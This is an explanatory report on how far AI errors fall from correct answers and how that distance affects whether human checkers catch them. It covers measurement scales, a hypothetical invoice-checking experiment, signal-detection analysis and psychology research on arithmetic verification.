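# How the distance of AI errors from correct answers affects human verification and teaming

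## What is error distance, and why might it matter to a person checking an AI?

Error distance is how far a wrong answer is from the correct one. Suppose an office manager asks two AI systems what 38 lunches at £12.50 each will cost. The correct total is £475, but one system answers £485 and the other answers £4,750. If the manager has a dozen other things to approve that morning, she may be more likely to let the £485 answer through.

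£485 seems the harder error to catch. She can reject £4,750 without doing the sum, because it implies £125 a head for lunch. This is a plausibility check, a quick judgement of whether an answer could be right, made without knowing the right answer. £485 passes easily, so she would have to do the arithmetic to find the mistake.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe human oversight as a critical and perhaps final safeguard, but warn that overseers can fail to detect inaccurate outputs. Few experiments directly vary how far the output is from the correct answer, so much of what people believe about whether overseers miss slight errors more often is inference.

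A near miss is a wrong output close to the correct one, and a far-off error is a wrong output distant from it. Both terms need a stated scale, because the same error can be a near miss on one scale and a far-off error on another.

### Four scales

For numerical answers, the absolute difference is the gap between the answer and the correct value, which is £10 for one lunch total and £4,275 for the other. The relative difference divides that gap by the correct value, giving about 2% and 900%. The same absolute difference can be a small or large relative difference, since an error of £10 is about 2% of the total but 80% of the price of a single lunch. Relative difference also treats high and low answers unequally, because a total ten times too high is 900% out, while one ten times too low is 90% out. The ratio of the answer to the correct value is therefore a better measure for misplaced decimal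 points.

Many answers are categories, and the distance between them can be counted in steps. If a hospital sorts patients into five levels of urgency and an AI puts a level 2 patient at level 3, the error is one step. Putting the same patient at level 5 is an error of three steps. Where categories nest inside one another, the distance is the number of levels up to the smallest group that contains both answers. Mistaking a rook for a carrion crow is therefore a smaller error than mistaking it for a mallard, because rooks and carrion crows belong to the same genus, while rooks and mallards share only the broader category of birds.

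Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, built a category scale for people who report illegal posts on social media and must pick the provision of German criminal law that a post breaks. A correct choice scores 0, a near miss 1, a related but wrong provision 2 and an out-of-scope provision 3. For a post that belongs under § 130 (hate speech), they give § 111 (incitement) as an example of a near miss and § 166 as an example of a related provision that is too broad. The scores only rank the choices. The difference between 1 and 2 may not be as large as the difference between 2 and 3, so an average score of 1.5 is hard to interpret.

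Researchers usually measure error distance in free text by similarity of meaning. If the correct summary is "The board postponed the vote until Thursday", then "until Friday" is a near error and "The board sold its headquarters" is a far one. They can ask people to rate the similarity, or use software that turns each sentence into a list of numbers and compares the lists. This software is known to handle negation poorly. It may place "The patient is allergic to penicillin" and "The patient is not allergic to penicillin" close together because they share a topic and nearly every word, although they contradict each other.

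*Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) describes a more basic difficulty with measuring error distance in large language models, the systems behind chatbots. In machine learning, error might mean a measurable difference between a predicted and an observed value, but these models produce text for which there is often no single verifiable value. Somebody has to choose a reference answer before the distance can be measured, and a different reference can give a different distance.

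Finally, one can measure distance as the fewest single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the wrong output into the right one. (For code, people may count changed lines.) On this scale the two lunch totals are equally far from the correct one, because £485 needs one digit changed and £4,750 needs one digit removed. So the claim that near misses are harder to catch means very little unless it specifies the scale.

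### What error distance is not

Severity is the harm an error does if nobody catches it. For the lunch bill, severity grows with numerical distance, but in other cases a small error can do great harm. Patients with rheumatoid arthritis who take methotrexate take it once a week. If an AI drafts the instruction as "once daily", only one word is wrong, but a patient who follows it can die. In milligrams per week the same error is sevenfold, so the distance again depends on the scale. In code, the error can be even smaller. On a Linux machine, the command `rm -rf /usr/lib/old` deletes one old folder. Adding a stray space after `/usr`, an edit distance of one, makes it delete most of the installed software.

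Large errors can also be harmless. An AI that dates a village pub to 1066 instead of 1866 is wrong by eight centuries, but the error does no harm if the date was only for a quiz. Circumstances alone can also make one error more severe than another of the same kind. When an AI on an automatic train fails to detect a person, the danger depends on whether that person is on the rails just ahead or far off to the side. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) takes up this contrast under the subtitle "Not all misses are alike". Sekwenz and colleagues likewise say that their error types do not form a universal severity ranking. They attach a different risk to each: a near miss may mislead because it is plausible, an overbroad category may lead to the removal of too much content, and an irrelevant category sends the report to the wrong place.

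Error distance is how far an AI's answer is from the correct one, which is separate from how difficult the task is. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) defines easy and hard tasks by the complexity of a diagram that an AI has to draw, from a chain of three nodes up to seven nodes with a fork. On either kind of task, the AI could misplace one arrow or draw something unrecognisable. Distance and difficulty are easy to confuse because an AI may make different errors on hard tasks, and because people who find a task hard are also worse at checking it. A comparison in which both vary cannot show which one mattered.

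Advice distance is the gap between the AI's answer and the person's own first answer. Suppose the manager had guessed £500 before she saw the AI's answer. The wrong answer of £485 is £15 from her guess and the correct answer of £475 is £25 from it, so the wrong answer looks better to her than the correct one would have.

A checker who does not know the correct answer can perceive only how far the AI's output is from what she expected, so error distance can influence her only to the extent that her expectations are roughly right. It therefore helps to record what the person thought before seeing the output. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) does this by separating the user's initial decision, the AI's advice and what the user does after seeing it. The weight of advice is also measured against the gap between a person's initial answer and the AI's, as the fraction of that gap the person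 moves after seeing the AI's answer.

Error distance is also separate from how human-like a mistake looks. Anthis and colleagues note that AI systems can fail at things people find easy, such as counting the letters in a common word. Such a miscount may be off by only one and still seem bizarre to a person. The £4,750 total is ten times too large, but a misplaced decimal point is a familiar human mistake. If people judge a system harshly after a strange mistake, they may be reacting to the strangeness rather than the distance.

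### The four steps of checking

Gaube and colleagues model oversight as a loop in which a person monitors the system, assesses the risk, decides whether to act and intervenes. Their loop covers whole organisations, from the radiologist who reads one scan to the compliance officer who follows up patient reports. When one person checks one answer, there are four steps: she notices that something may be wrong, decides whether to accept the answer, corrects it if she does not, and revises her trust in the system. These steps are worth separating because a person can do one without the next, such as doubting an answer but not looking it up. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) similarly groups earlier studies by whether they focus on skepticism, verification or reliance.

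Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection, in which a person gathers cues until the evidence is strong enough to justify stepping in. Their examples of cues include outputs that fall outside the expected range or break the rules of a field. An error far from the correct answer should supply more of these cues than a near miss, which may supply none. Breakthrough Journal's *When the Machine Is Usually Right* argues that when an error leaves no obvious trace, nothing prompts the user to review it.

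However, how easily a person spots a far-off error depends on what they already know. A physician can usually recognise a clinically implausible recommendation, as Breakthrough Journal points out, but someone with no idea what lunch costs would not notice that £4,750 is wrong. Good presentation can also hide a large error. For example, a court ruling invented by an AI may come with a perfectly formatted citation.

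Distance could also change how much effort it takes to decide whether to accept an answer. The manager can reject £4,750 at once. She can settle a vague doubt about £485 only by doing the multiplication herself, and if she is busy, she may prefer to let the doubt go. Gaube and colleagues mention productivity targets that reward rapid acceptance of AI outputs, which would also encourage her to accept the figure without checking.

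Three terms describe how such decisions turn out. Suppose she reviews 100 totals, of which 20 are wrong. If she catches 15 of them, her detection rate is 75%, and the 5 she accepts are cases of overreliance. If she also reports 8 of the 80 correct totals as wrong, those 8 are false alarms.

Overreliance means accepting an AI output that is wrong, though some researchers use the word more broadly. *Show me the evidence* (2026) includes handing a decision to an AI when that is inappropriate, and *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) includes inattention caused by trust in the automation. The 2025 paper excludes AI errors that no human over-trusted. The opposite failure is under-reliance, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines as rejecting correct AI advice.

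Detection rates can differ between near misses and far-off errors. False alarms cannot be divided by distance, because every correct output has a distance of zero. But they still limit what researchers can conclude from a high detection rate. A manager who rejected all 100 totals would catch every error without distinguishing wrong totals from right ones. Researchers therefore also estimate sensitivity, which is the ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones, independent of a person's general readiness to say "wrong".

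Correcting a near miss often takes only a tiny change once someone has found it. Finding it may be most of the work, so the time and effort needed to correct an output need not be proportional to the number of edits. When an error is far off, it may be sensible to discard the answer and start again, but the replacement may also be wrong. Suppose the correct figure is £475, and the manager rejects £4,750 and writes in £500 from memory. The residual error, meaning what is left after her revision, is £25, whereas accepting an answer of £485 would have left an error of £10.

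People revise their trust in a system based on the errors they find. If the manager doesn't notice a near miss, she learns nothing about the system or believes it got another answer right. Catching a far-off error may persuade her that it can't do sums at all. But a small error may also be enough to damage her trust. Anthis and colleagues describe an established pattern called algorithm aversion, in which people stop using fairly simple algorithmic tools after seeing even minor mistakes and penalise the tool more harshly than they would a human adviser.

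### Two opposing expectations

Many people expect near misses to be worse than obvious errors because they are harder to notice. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) says that obvious fabrications are easy to catch and that the real trouble comes from false answers that sound convincing. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025), 66% of the roughly 31,000 developers who answered the question named AI solutions that are "almost right, but not quite" as a frustration, and 45% said debugging AI-generated code takes more time. A Sonar survey, reported in ITPro's *So much for ‘trust but verify’*, found that 61% of developers agreed that AI often produces code that looks correct but isn't reliable. Fewer than half said they review AI code before committing it (saving it to the project's shared record).

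These figures are weaker support than they look. Nobody measured how close the "almost right" code was to working code, and Sonar is a code review company with an interest in the result. More importantly, developers who complain about an almost-right solution have already noticed the error, so their complaints are good evidence that near misses are tiresome to repair but don't show how many go unnoticed.

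The opposite expectation is that far-off errors are worse, either because they do more damage when the checker misses them or because they drive people away from a system that is usually right. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that human-factors research calls relying on automation too much "misuse" and relying on it too little "disuse". Unnoticed near misses would encourage misuse. A few far-off errors might lead to disuse, and the person would then also lose the system's correct answers.

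Both expectations can be true, since one concerns how often errors get through and the other concerns what happens when they do, or when somebody catches them. The manager would have to approve more than 400 totals that were each £10 too high before they cost as much as one mistakenly approved £4,750 bill. Whether near misses or far-off errors do more harm overall depends on how steeply detection and harm each rise with distance. For a dose or a line of code, harm may not rise with distance at all.

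## How can an experiment isolate the effect of error distance?

The near misses and far-off errors that an AI happens to make may also differ in task difficulty and in how many words are wrong, so we could learn little about the effect of distance by comparing them. An experimenter therefore has to create the errors, or choose them carefully, so that little besides distance varies. The invoice experiment below and its results are hypothetical, but real studies have used most of its parts.

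### A model experiment

The experimenter writes 100 catering orders, such as "38 lunches at £12.50 each", and pairs each with a correct AI total, here £475. She then makes two wrong versions of every total. The near miss is £485, about 2% too high, and the far-off error is £975, a little over twice the correct figure. On half the orders, the errors are too low instead, so participants can't just look for high totals. Each participant sees an order with one total and says whether the total is right.

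Nobody should see the same order twice, because someone who has already worked out that 38 lunches cost £475 would catch any later error in that order. The experimenter therefore divides the orders into five blocks and the participants into five groups, and rotates the versions:

| Participants | Orders 1–20 | Orders 21–40 | Orders 41–60 | Orders 61–80 | Orders 81–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | near | far | correct | correct | correct |
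| Group 2 | correct | near | far | correct | correct |
| Group 3 | correct | correct | near | far | correct |
| Group 4 | correct | correct | correct | near | far |
| Group 5 | far | correct | correct | correct | near |

Each participant judges 20 near misses, 20 far-off errors and 60 correct totals, in random order. Every order serves as a near miss for one group and as a far-off error for another, so a hard order affects both error types equally. This rotation is called a Latin square. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) used one in *Catch Me if You Search*, with 54 questions and three versions of a chatbot's answer to each. Each participant in that study saw nine questions, three per version.

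Before the main experiment, a separate group of raters sees each wrong total beside the correct one and rates how far off it is. The raters must see the correct total because if they saw only £975 and judged how obviously wrong it looked, they would already be doing the detection task, and the main experiment would just repeat their answers. The experimenter drops any order for which the raters don't rate the far-off error as clearly further from the correct total than the near miss.

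This step is barely needed with numbers but essential with text. Nahar and colleagues had two language models confirm that the correct answer did not follow from either false version. That check shows both versions are false, but not that readers see one as further from the truth.

### Confounds and their remedies

The rotation controls for item difficulty, but the wrong totals can still differ in the clues they contain. A sharp participant could catch the near miss, £485, by noticing that it isn't a multiple of £12.50. That check wouldn't catch the far-off error, £975, which is a multiple. No single order isolates the effect of distance perfectly, which is one reason to use 100 of them.

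Both wrong totals change one digit of £475. The £4,750 from the earlier example would be a worse choice here because its extra digit makes it look different on the page. This problem is larger in text. If the near miss changes one word of a summary and the far-off error changes six, the reader has six chances to notice the far-off error. An experiment can avoid this by replacing the same single word in both versions. If the board postponed a vote until Thursday, the near miss can replace "Thursday" with "Friday", and the far-off error can replace it with "2040".

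Near and far errors can also differ in tone. Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, asked a chatbot for slightly and badly wrong answers about the colour of the sun seen from space. The slightly wrong answer changed white to a pale violet hue, while the badly wrong one changed it to neon green and added that space agencies were closely guarding the secret. A reader who rejects the second answer may be reacting to the conspiracy rather than the colour. In the 2025 experiment, Nahar and colleagues told the models to keep all versions to two or three sentences and the false ones believable, which should help. But they also told the models to make "substantial and noticeable changes" for the far version, so a finding that people notice far errors would partly reflect that instruction.

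In the invoice task, severity rises with distance, and a participant might check more carefully for expensive errors. To prevent this, the experimenter can tell participants that the supplier rejects any incorrect payment and charges a fixed £20 fee, and she can pay the same bonus for every error caught. She could also vary severity separately, with a £20 fee on some orders and a £200 fee on others, to learn whether severity matters at a given distance.

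The error rate also matters. People tend to miss a target more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In the model experiment, 40% of totals are wrong, lower than the two thirds in both experiments by Nahar and colleagues but still far higher than in most offices. The experimenter could run a second version with 5% errors to see whether the gap between near and far errors changes.

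Near misses and far-off errors should also be equally common, or participants may learn to look for the more common kind. Checking false alarms might not reveal this bias. In *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, people looked for two kinds of target, and changing which kind was more common had no detectable effect on false alarms.

Order matters because a participant who has just caught a wrong total of £975 may scrutinise the next few totals more closely. Randomising the order for each person spreads this effect evenly, and the experimenter can also test for it by comparing the totals that follow a far-off error with the rest. Feedback after each answer would make the problem worse, because participants would learn how subtle the errors are and adjust. In *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, participants in the "Bad" false-feedback condition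 raised more false alarms than those in the control condition, while sensitivity did not differ significantly. It is safest to give no feedback until the end.

Without feedback, however, people rely more on what they were told at the start. *Great expectations* reports that a small change to the initial instructions altered how people performed a visual search. All participants should therefore read the same instructions, including the statement of how many errors to expect.

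Finally, participants differ in what they know about the price of lunch. To account for this, the experimenter can ask each person for an estimate before showing the AI's total, which also yields the advice distance, but asking may prompt a plausibility check that they would not otherwise have made. In their 2024 experiment, Nahar and colleagues chose not to ask whether participants knew the answers, because the question would have made everyone more concerned with accuracy. As a compromise, the experimenter can collect estimates from a random half of the participants and test the other half's knowledge after the experiment, then compare the two halves to see whether asking affected the results.

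People can also be confident in a wrong answer, which is a separate difficulty from not knowing the right one. Both experiments by Nahar and colleagues drew on a set of questions about common misconceptions, such as what happens if you swallow chewing gum. If a false answer matches a popular belief, readers may accept it however far it is from the truth.

### Invented errors and real ones

All of the errors so far are invented. Inventing errors lets the experimenter control their distance from the correct answer, but the results may not carry over to the errors that AI systems make. When a language model gets a total wrong, it may also write out working that supports the wrong total. If the experimenter changes only the final figure, the working beside it will still be correct, and a participant could catch the error by noticing the mismatch. To prevent this, the experimenter can remove the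 working from every version or rewrite it to fit each wrong total, and rewriting it is closer to real use.

Using a model's real errors guarantees realism, but its near misses and far-off errors tend to fall on different questions. An experimenter could run a model many times on the same 100 orders and collect all its wrong totals. The model would make both a near miss and a far-off error on some orders, and those orders allow a fair comparison. But a strong model may make too few errors on any one order, and the orders with both kinds of error may be unusual.

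I would not treat either kind of error as sufficient.

 

An experiment with invented errors can show that an error's distance from the correct answer affects whether people detect it. A second experiment with real errors can then test whether its results predict which errors people catch in practice.

### What to record

For every total, the experimenter records the participant's verdict, how long it took and how confident the participant was. Participants who judge a total wrong should also enter the total they think is right. This distinguishes those who found the error from those who guessed, and it gives the residual error and the effort needed to correct the total. At the end, participants choose whether to use the AI for another ten orders, which is a better measure of continued use than asking whether they trust it.

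Researchers have not settled on one set of measures. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* lists earlier experiments that measured outcomes such as the error detection rate, acceptance of an incorrect prediction, and whether a product researcher adopts an AI persona's made-up answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* finds no consensus on how to measure appropriate reliance, and notes that researchers use the term interchangeably with appropriate trust. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI*, some studies report reliance on good and bad outputs separately, while others report a sum or a ratio of the two. A sum is a poor choice for studying error distance because it can stay the same while people overlook more near misses and accept more correct answers.

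If participants give a first answer, the experimenter can also count how often the AI's advice changed it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* counts over-reliance only when a person starts out right, receives wrong advice and switches to it. This measure is narrower than counting every wrong output a person accepts. It excludes people whose first answer already matched the AI's wrong one, since the experimenter can't tell whether they relied on the AI.

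### Sensitivity and the shared false-alarm rate

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* using signal detection theory to separate a checker's sensitivity to errors from her readiness to say "wrong". The theory assumes that every output, even a correct one, gives her some evidence of an error, and that she says "wrong" when this evidence exceeds her threshold.

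Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average evidence from wrong outputs and the average evidence from correct ones, in standard deviations:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the standard normal curve. It gives 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. Suppose participants report 40% of near misses, 80% of far-off errors and 10% of correct totals as wrong. Then:

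- Near misses: z(0.40) − z(0.10) = −0.25 + 1.28 = 1.03
- Far-off errors: z(0.80) − z(0.10) = 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12

On this measure, participants are about twice as good at telling correct totals from far-off errors as from near misses.

Both calculations use the same 10% because a correct total is neither near nor far. When near and far errors arrive in random order, the participant doesn't know which kind to expect, so she has to apply one threshold to every total. Memory researchers use the same design. In *Effect of levels-of-processing on rates of forgetting*, the immediate test mixed ten deeply studied and ten shallowly studied words with a single set of 40 new words.

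The difference between the two d′ values, about 1.09, therefore doesn't depend on the false-alarm rate. The false-alarm rate still affects each individual value. If participants had also called 40% of correct totals wrong, d′ for near misses would be zero, and their 40% detection rate would show no ability to spot near misses.

Researchers often measure response bias, the general readiness to say "wrong", as c, which is minus half the sum of the two z values. Here participants used one threshold throughout, yet c comes to 0.77 for near misses and 0.22 for far-off errors, which could be mistaken for greater caution about near misses. Reporting the threshold itself, −z(0.10) = 1.28, is clearer.

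If one group saw only near misses and another only far-off errors, each group would have its own false-alarm rate. Suppose the near-miss group reported 55% of errors and 20% of correct totals as wrong. Its detection rate is higher than 40%, but its d′ is 0.97, so this group is more willing to say "wrong" without being any better at spotting near misses.

Mixing the errors may also change sensitivity itself. Caplan and Guitard (2026), in *Spaced repetition and list-strength in recognition memory*, describe experiments comparing memory for words that people had studied for a long or a short time. In several of these experiments, the advantage of longer study was smaller when both kinds of word shared a list than when they had separate lists. Memory for words may not work like checking invoices, but the result is a good reason to run both versions. The mixed version is closer to ordinary use,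 where a person doesn't know what kind of error is coming.

The d′ formula has no finite answer when a rate is 0% or 100%, which happens easily with few trials. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses a common correction that adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of trials, and does the same for false alarms. Somebody who catches all 20 far-off errors then gets a rate of 97.6%, while somebody who catches three out of three gets 87.5%. If their false-alarm rates are the same, their d′ values differ by about 0.8 even though neither missed an error.

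*Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses the term "false alarm" differently from this report. It treats correct advice as the signal, so a false alarm there means accepting wrong advice, whereas here it means rejecting a correct output.

d′ may add little to the plain percentage of correct judgements. *How Analytic Approaches Shape Deception Detection Results* reanalysed 14 lie-detection experiments and found that sensitivity and percentage correct were almost perfectly correlated. In such data, both measures would rank people in nearly the same order. d′ is most useful when groups differ in how readily they say "wrong". It also assumes that evidence of an error comes in degrees. This suits a participant with a vague sense that a total looks high better than one who correctly multiplies 38 by £12.50 and is nearly certain. The second participant's detection rate may mostly show how often she did the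 sum. The experimenter should therefore report the raw rates alongside d′ and record whether participants used a calculator.

### Checking time

Suppose participants take 20 seconds to reject a near miss, 13 seconds to reject a far-off error and 6 seconds to accept a wrong total of either kind. They catch 40% of near misses and 80% of far-off errors, as before. The average time is then:

- Near misses: 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 6 = 11.6 seconds
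- Far-off errors: 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 6 = 11.6 seconds

The average checking times are identical, although rejecting a near miss takes seven seconds longer, because the near-miss average combines a few slow rejections with many quick acceptances. With slightly different numbers, near misses would appear quicker to check only because people wrongly accepted so many of them.

The experimenter has to report times separately for errors caught, errors missed and correct totals accepted, with the last group as the baseline. If people accept near misses as quickly as correct totals, they probably noticed nothing. If they take longer, they may have had a doubt and dismissed it. The experimenter also has to report time spent on false alarms separately, to measure how much time people waste on correct outputs.

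*On the noisy spatiotopic encoding of word positions during reading* offers a precedent for analyzing response times, from a task in which people detect changes to text. Its analysis separates "same" and "different" responses and takes the logarithm of the times so that a few very slow responses don't dominate. By contrast, Sekwenz and colleagues' hypothesis about decision time covered only trials where the AI was correct, so it doesn't address how long people take to reject errors.

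Separating the outcomes introduces a selection problem. The near misses that people catch probably come disproportionately from careful participants and easy orders, while almost everyone catches the far-off errors, so comparing the two sets of times partly compares different people. Comparing times within each participant and each order can reduce this problem but can't eliminate it.

Participants can also trade accuracy for speed. One who wants to finish early may accept anything that looks reasonable and overlook many near misses, while another may multiply out every order, which is slower but catches more of them. If people catch near misses as often as larger errors but take longer to do so, distance affects time rather than accuracy, and an experiment that reported only detection would find no effect.

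One remedy is to control how long participants can check each order. The experimenter gives them 5 seconds per order in some blocks, 15 in others and 60 in the rest, and calculates d′ for each error distance at each limit. If the gap in d′ between near and far errors disappears at 60 seconds, near misses were hard to catch only because people stopped too soon. If the gap remains, more time won't close it. The experimenter should also run a version without time limits, because people at work decide for themselves when to stop checking.

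### The distance-detection curve

A regression can estimate all of this at once, using every individual verdict instead of averages:

z(probability of saying "wrong") = b₀ + b₁ × wrong + b₂ × wrong × distance + person + item

Here "wrong" is 1 for a wrong total and 0 for a correct one, and "distance" is 0 for a near miss and 1 for a far-off error. With the figures above, b₀ is −1.28, b₁ is 1.03 and b₂ is 1.09 for a typical person and order. A correct total gives −1.28, which corresponds to the 10% false-alarm rate. A near miss gives −1.28 + 1.03 = −0.25, a 40% hit rate, and a far-off error gives −1.28 + 1.03 + 1.09 = 0.84, an 80% hit rate. So b₁ is d′ for near misses, and b₂ is the increase in d′ from near misses to far-off errors. *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases* uses a simpler version of the same model, in which one coefficient gives d′.

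The person term accounts for some participants saying "wrong" more readily than others, and the item term accounts for some orders seeming more suspicious. A fuller model also lets the effect of distance vary between people and between orders. *A Tutorial for Deception Detection Analysis* (Zloteanu and Vuorre, 2024) recommends such models because they handle small numbers of trials without the correction for rates of 0% and 100%.

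Leaving out the item term is a common mistake. An analysis without it treats the 100 orders as the only ones that matter, so it overstates how confident anyone can be about other orders. This can change a study's conclusion. In the first study of *Some Evidence That Truth-Tellers Are More Attractive Than Liars*, a conventional analysis supported the hypotheses, but a model with item effects did not. Larger studies later supported the hypotheses under the stricter analysis, but the first study alone had not established them.

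Testing two distances can show that detection rises, but not how it rises between them. Suppose again that people catch 40% of errors at £485 and 80% at £975. Detection might climb steadily between those totals, or it might stay at 40% until the total stops being believable and then jump. The difference matters to an office because, in the second case, a £600 bill that still seemed believable would be as hard to catch as a £485 one.

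Adding an error at a third distance, such as £575, makes it possible to begin telling them apart, and five distances would work better. Changing one digit of £475 can produce £485, £495, £575, £675 and £975, which are about 2%, 4%, 21%, 42% and 105% too high. *Explaining the Timing of Natural Scene Understanding with a Computational Model* used a comparable design for pictures, mixing five levels of difficulty within every block and collecting 960 judgements from each of only eight people.

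The experimenter should first estimate detection separately at each distance, without assuming any shape, and then test whether a straight line fits. She also has to state the scale she uses for distance, because a line that is straight against the ratio of the totals' logarithms would bend against pounds. The scores for categories like those of Sekwenz and colleagues only rank the choices, so a straight line has no clear meaning there and separate estimates are better.

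### One error per person

Some experiments show each participant only one error. Sekwenz and colleagues showed each participant who had AI help two illegal posts among ten harmless ones. The AI's suggestion was correct for one illegal post and wrong for the other, in counterbalanced order. The type of error varied between participants, with roughly 100 participants per type.

Participants in this design haven't learned from earlier errors what to look for, so the result is closer to what happens when a usually reliable system fails. The design can also estimate an average difference quite well. With 100 people per distance and detection rates of 40% and 80%, the 95% margin of error on the 40-point gap is about 12 points. The same number of people would not be enough to reliably detect a 10-point gap.

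But an experimenter can learn very little about a person from whether she caught a single error. With one error and one correct output, and with the usual correction, her d′ can only be −1.35, 0 or 1.35. The experimenter can't tell whether the same person finds near misses harder to catch than far-off errors. A 40% detection rate for near misses could also mean either that everyone catches some of them or that a careful minority catches nearly all of them. If it's a careful minority, an office could choose its checkers better, but if everyone catches only some, it would have to change how everyone checks.

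## Why are far-off answers usually quicker to reject than near misses?

Psychologists have used a simpler version of the invoice task, called arithmetic verification, since the early 1970s. A person sees an equation such as 8 + 4 = 13 and presses one button for true or another for false. Adults judge most of these equations correctly, so researchers mainly measure how long each decision takes.

People usually reject a wrong answer faster when it is further from the correct one. Psychologists call this the split effect, where the "split" is the gap between the displayed answer and the correct one. In *Retrieval processes in arithmetic production and verification*, Campbell and Tarling (1996) give the example of 4 + 8 = 13, which takes longer to reject than 4 + 8 = 17.

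People also tend to take longer to reject a false equation than to accept a true one. Campbell and Fugelsang (2001), in *Strategy choice for arithmetic verification*, timed 48 students, who took an average of 1,682 milliseconds to reject a false sum and 1,492 to accept a true one. No false sum there was more than 4 away from the correct answer. With much larger errors, the order can reverse. According to Campbell and Tarling, Ashcraft and Stazyk found in 1981 that people rejected sums that were off by 13 (as 4 + 8 = 25 would be) faster than they accepted true ones.

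The split effect can be very small. In *Dissociation between arithmetic relatedness and distance effects is modulated by task properties*, people checking multiplications took 583 milliseconds to reject far-off answers and 606 to reject near ones. They were also more accurate on the far-off answers, correctly rejecting 97% of them.

Extra distance also helps less as the distance grows. *Brain-mechanistic responses to varying difficulty levels of approximate solutions to arithmetic problems* compared small, medium and large splits, with roughly equal steps between them. People were 196 milliseconds faster with medium splits than with small ones, but only 36 milliseconds faster again with large ones, and accuracy improved only between small and medium. If checking invoices works the same way, detection would rise steeply at first as errors grew, then level off.

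### Three accounts of how people check a sum

The oldest explanation is that people work out the answer and compare it with the one shown. Campbell and Tarling describe a four-stage version that Ashcraft and Battaglia introduced in 1978. The person reads the equation, finds the correct answer (adults usually remember it), decides whether the two answers match, and presses a button.

Ashcraft's explanation is that a problem brings to mind nearby numbers as well as the correct answer. When someone reads 4 + 8, the number 12 is the most active in her memory, but 13 is more active than 17. She therefore takes longer to reject 13 and is more likely to accept it by mistake. If the third stage were a simple match, distance would make no difference, because neither 13 nor 17 is 12.

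This account doesn't easily explain the sums that were off by 13. If people always work out the answer first, they do the same work for 4 + 8 = 25 as for 4 + 8 = 12, so it isn't obvious why they should reject the false equation faster than they accept the true one. Campbell and Tarling take the result as a sign that people can recognise an implausible equation without retrieving the answer.

This is the plausibility check from the lunch example. It would let people reject far-off errors quickly and do a proper calculation only for near misses. Once an answer is absurd, extra distance shouldn't make it any quicker to reject, which fits the small difference in response time between medium and large splits. The check doesn't have to come before the calculation. Campbell and Fugelsang suggest that people may notice a discrepancy of more than about 2 while still working out the answer.

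Zbrodoff and Logan (2000), in *When it hurts to be misled*, favour a third account, which they had proposed in 1990. They think people usually judge the whole equation by how familiar it seems, without producing the answer themselves. An error that seems familiar would then be slow to reject, whether it is near the correct answer or far from it. For example, people take longer to reject 3 + 4 = 12 than 3 + 4 = 11, even though 12 is further from 7, because 12 is the answer to 3 × 4.

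In a 1990 experiment, Zbrodoff and Logan tested whether people work out the answer to a sum before judging the answer they are shown. They displayed a problem such as "3 + 4 =" and then, after a delay, the full equation. People who did the sum during the delay would then only have to compare two numbers, which should take no longer for large sums than for small ones. But people were still slower on large sums, even when they controlled the delay themselves. Zbrodoff and Logan concluded that people had waited for the whole equation before judging it.

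Campbell and Tarling found more evidence against the first account by studying mistakes. When people get a multiplication wrong, they often give the correct answer to an earlier problem. The experiment alternated between problems to answer and equations to verify. Wrong answers matched answers from earlier answering trials about 90% more often than chance, but matched answers from earlier verification trials only about 13% more often than chance. If people verified equations by retrieving the answer in the usual way, the two figures should have been closer.

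People probably use all three methods. Campbell and Fugelsang asked their students after every equation how they had solved it. The students reported recognising whether it looked right on 39.5% of trials, calculating on 33.1% and remembering the answer on 23.9%. These are only self-reports, but a second group that wasn't asked about its methods showed the same pattern of response times and errors.

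Students also said they calculated more often when the equation was in words ("three + four = eight") than when it was in digits, on 41% of trials compared with 25%. An unfamiliar layout may therefore lead people to do the sum. Calculation took about half a second longer than the other two methods.

Recordings of brain activity show that numerical distance isn't the only kind of closeness that matters, though they haven't settled which account is right. *N400 Effects Reflect Activation Spread During Retrieval of Arithmetic Facts* recorded scalp electrical activity in 16 people while they checked 600 multiplications. The N400 is a brain response that is weaker when the context has already brought an item to mind. The results suggested that a problem activates only wrong answers that are both numerically plausible and in the times table of one of its numbers. For 5 × 8 = 40, this would include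 32 but not 34, even though 34 is closer to 40.

A wrong answer from the right times table should then be especially hard to reject, and *Neighborhood consistency in mental arithmetic* cites evidence that this is true when the answer is also close to the correct product. But in the experiment with the 23-millisecond split effect, people rejected answers from the right times table about as fast as unrelated ones. Such results are hard to interpret because several processes may run in parallel, and a single response time can't separate them. Avanchini, Soltesz and Szucs (2015) suggested this in *Separating stages of arithmetic verification*, after finding that brain responses to an incorrect answer, an unexpected one and a numerically distant one overlap in time.

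### Which checks does an error fail?

Suppose someone asks an AI for 23 × 17, which is 391. A person can test its answer without doing the full multiplication. Both numbers are close to 20, so the answer should be around 400. Both are odd, so the answer must be odd. The last digits, 3 and 7, multiply to 21, so the answer must end in 1. The table applies these checks to four wrong answers.

| Wrong answer | Distance from 391 | Size | Odd or even | Last digit |
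|---|---|---|---|---|
| 392 | 1 | passes | fails | fails |
| 381 | 10 | passes | passes | passes |
| 481 | 90 | borderline | passes | passes |
| 3,910 | 3,519 | fails | fails | fails |

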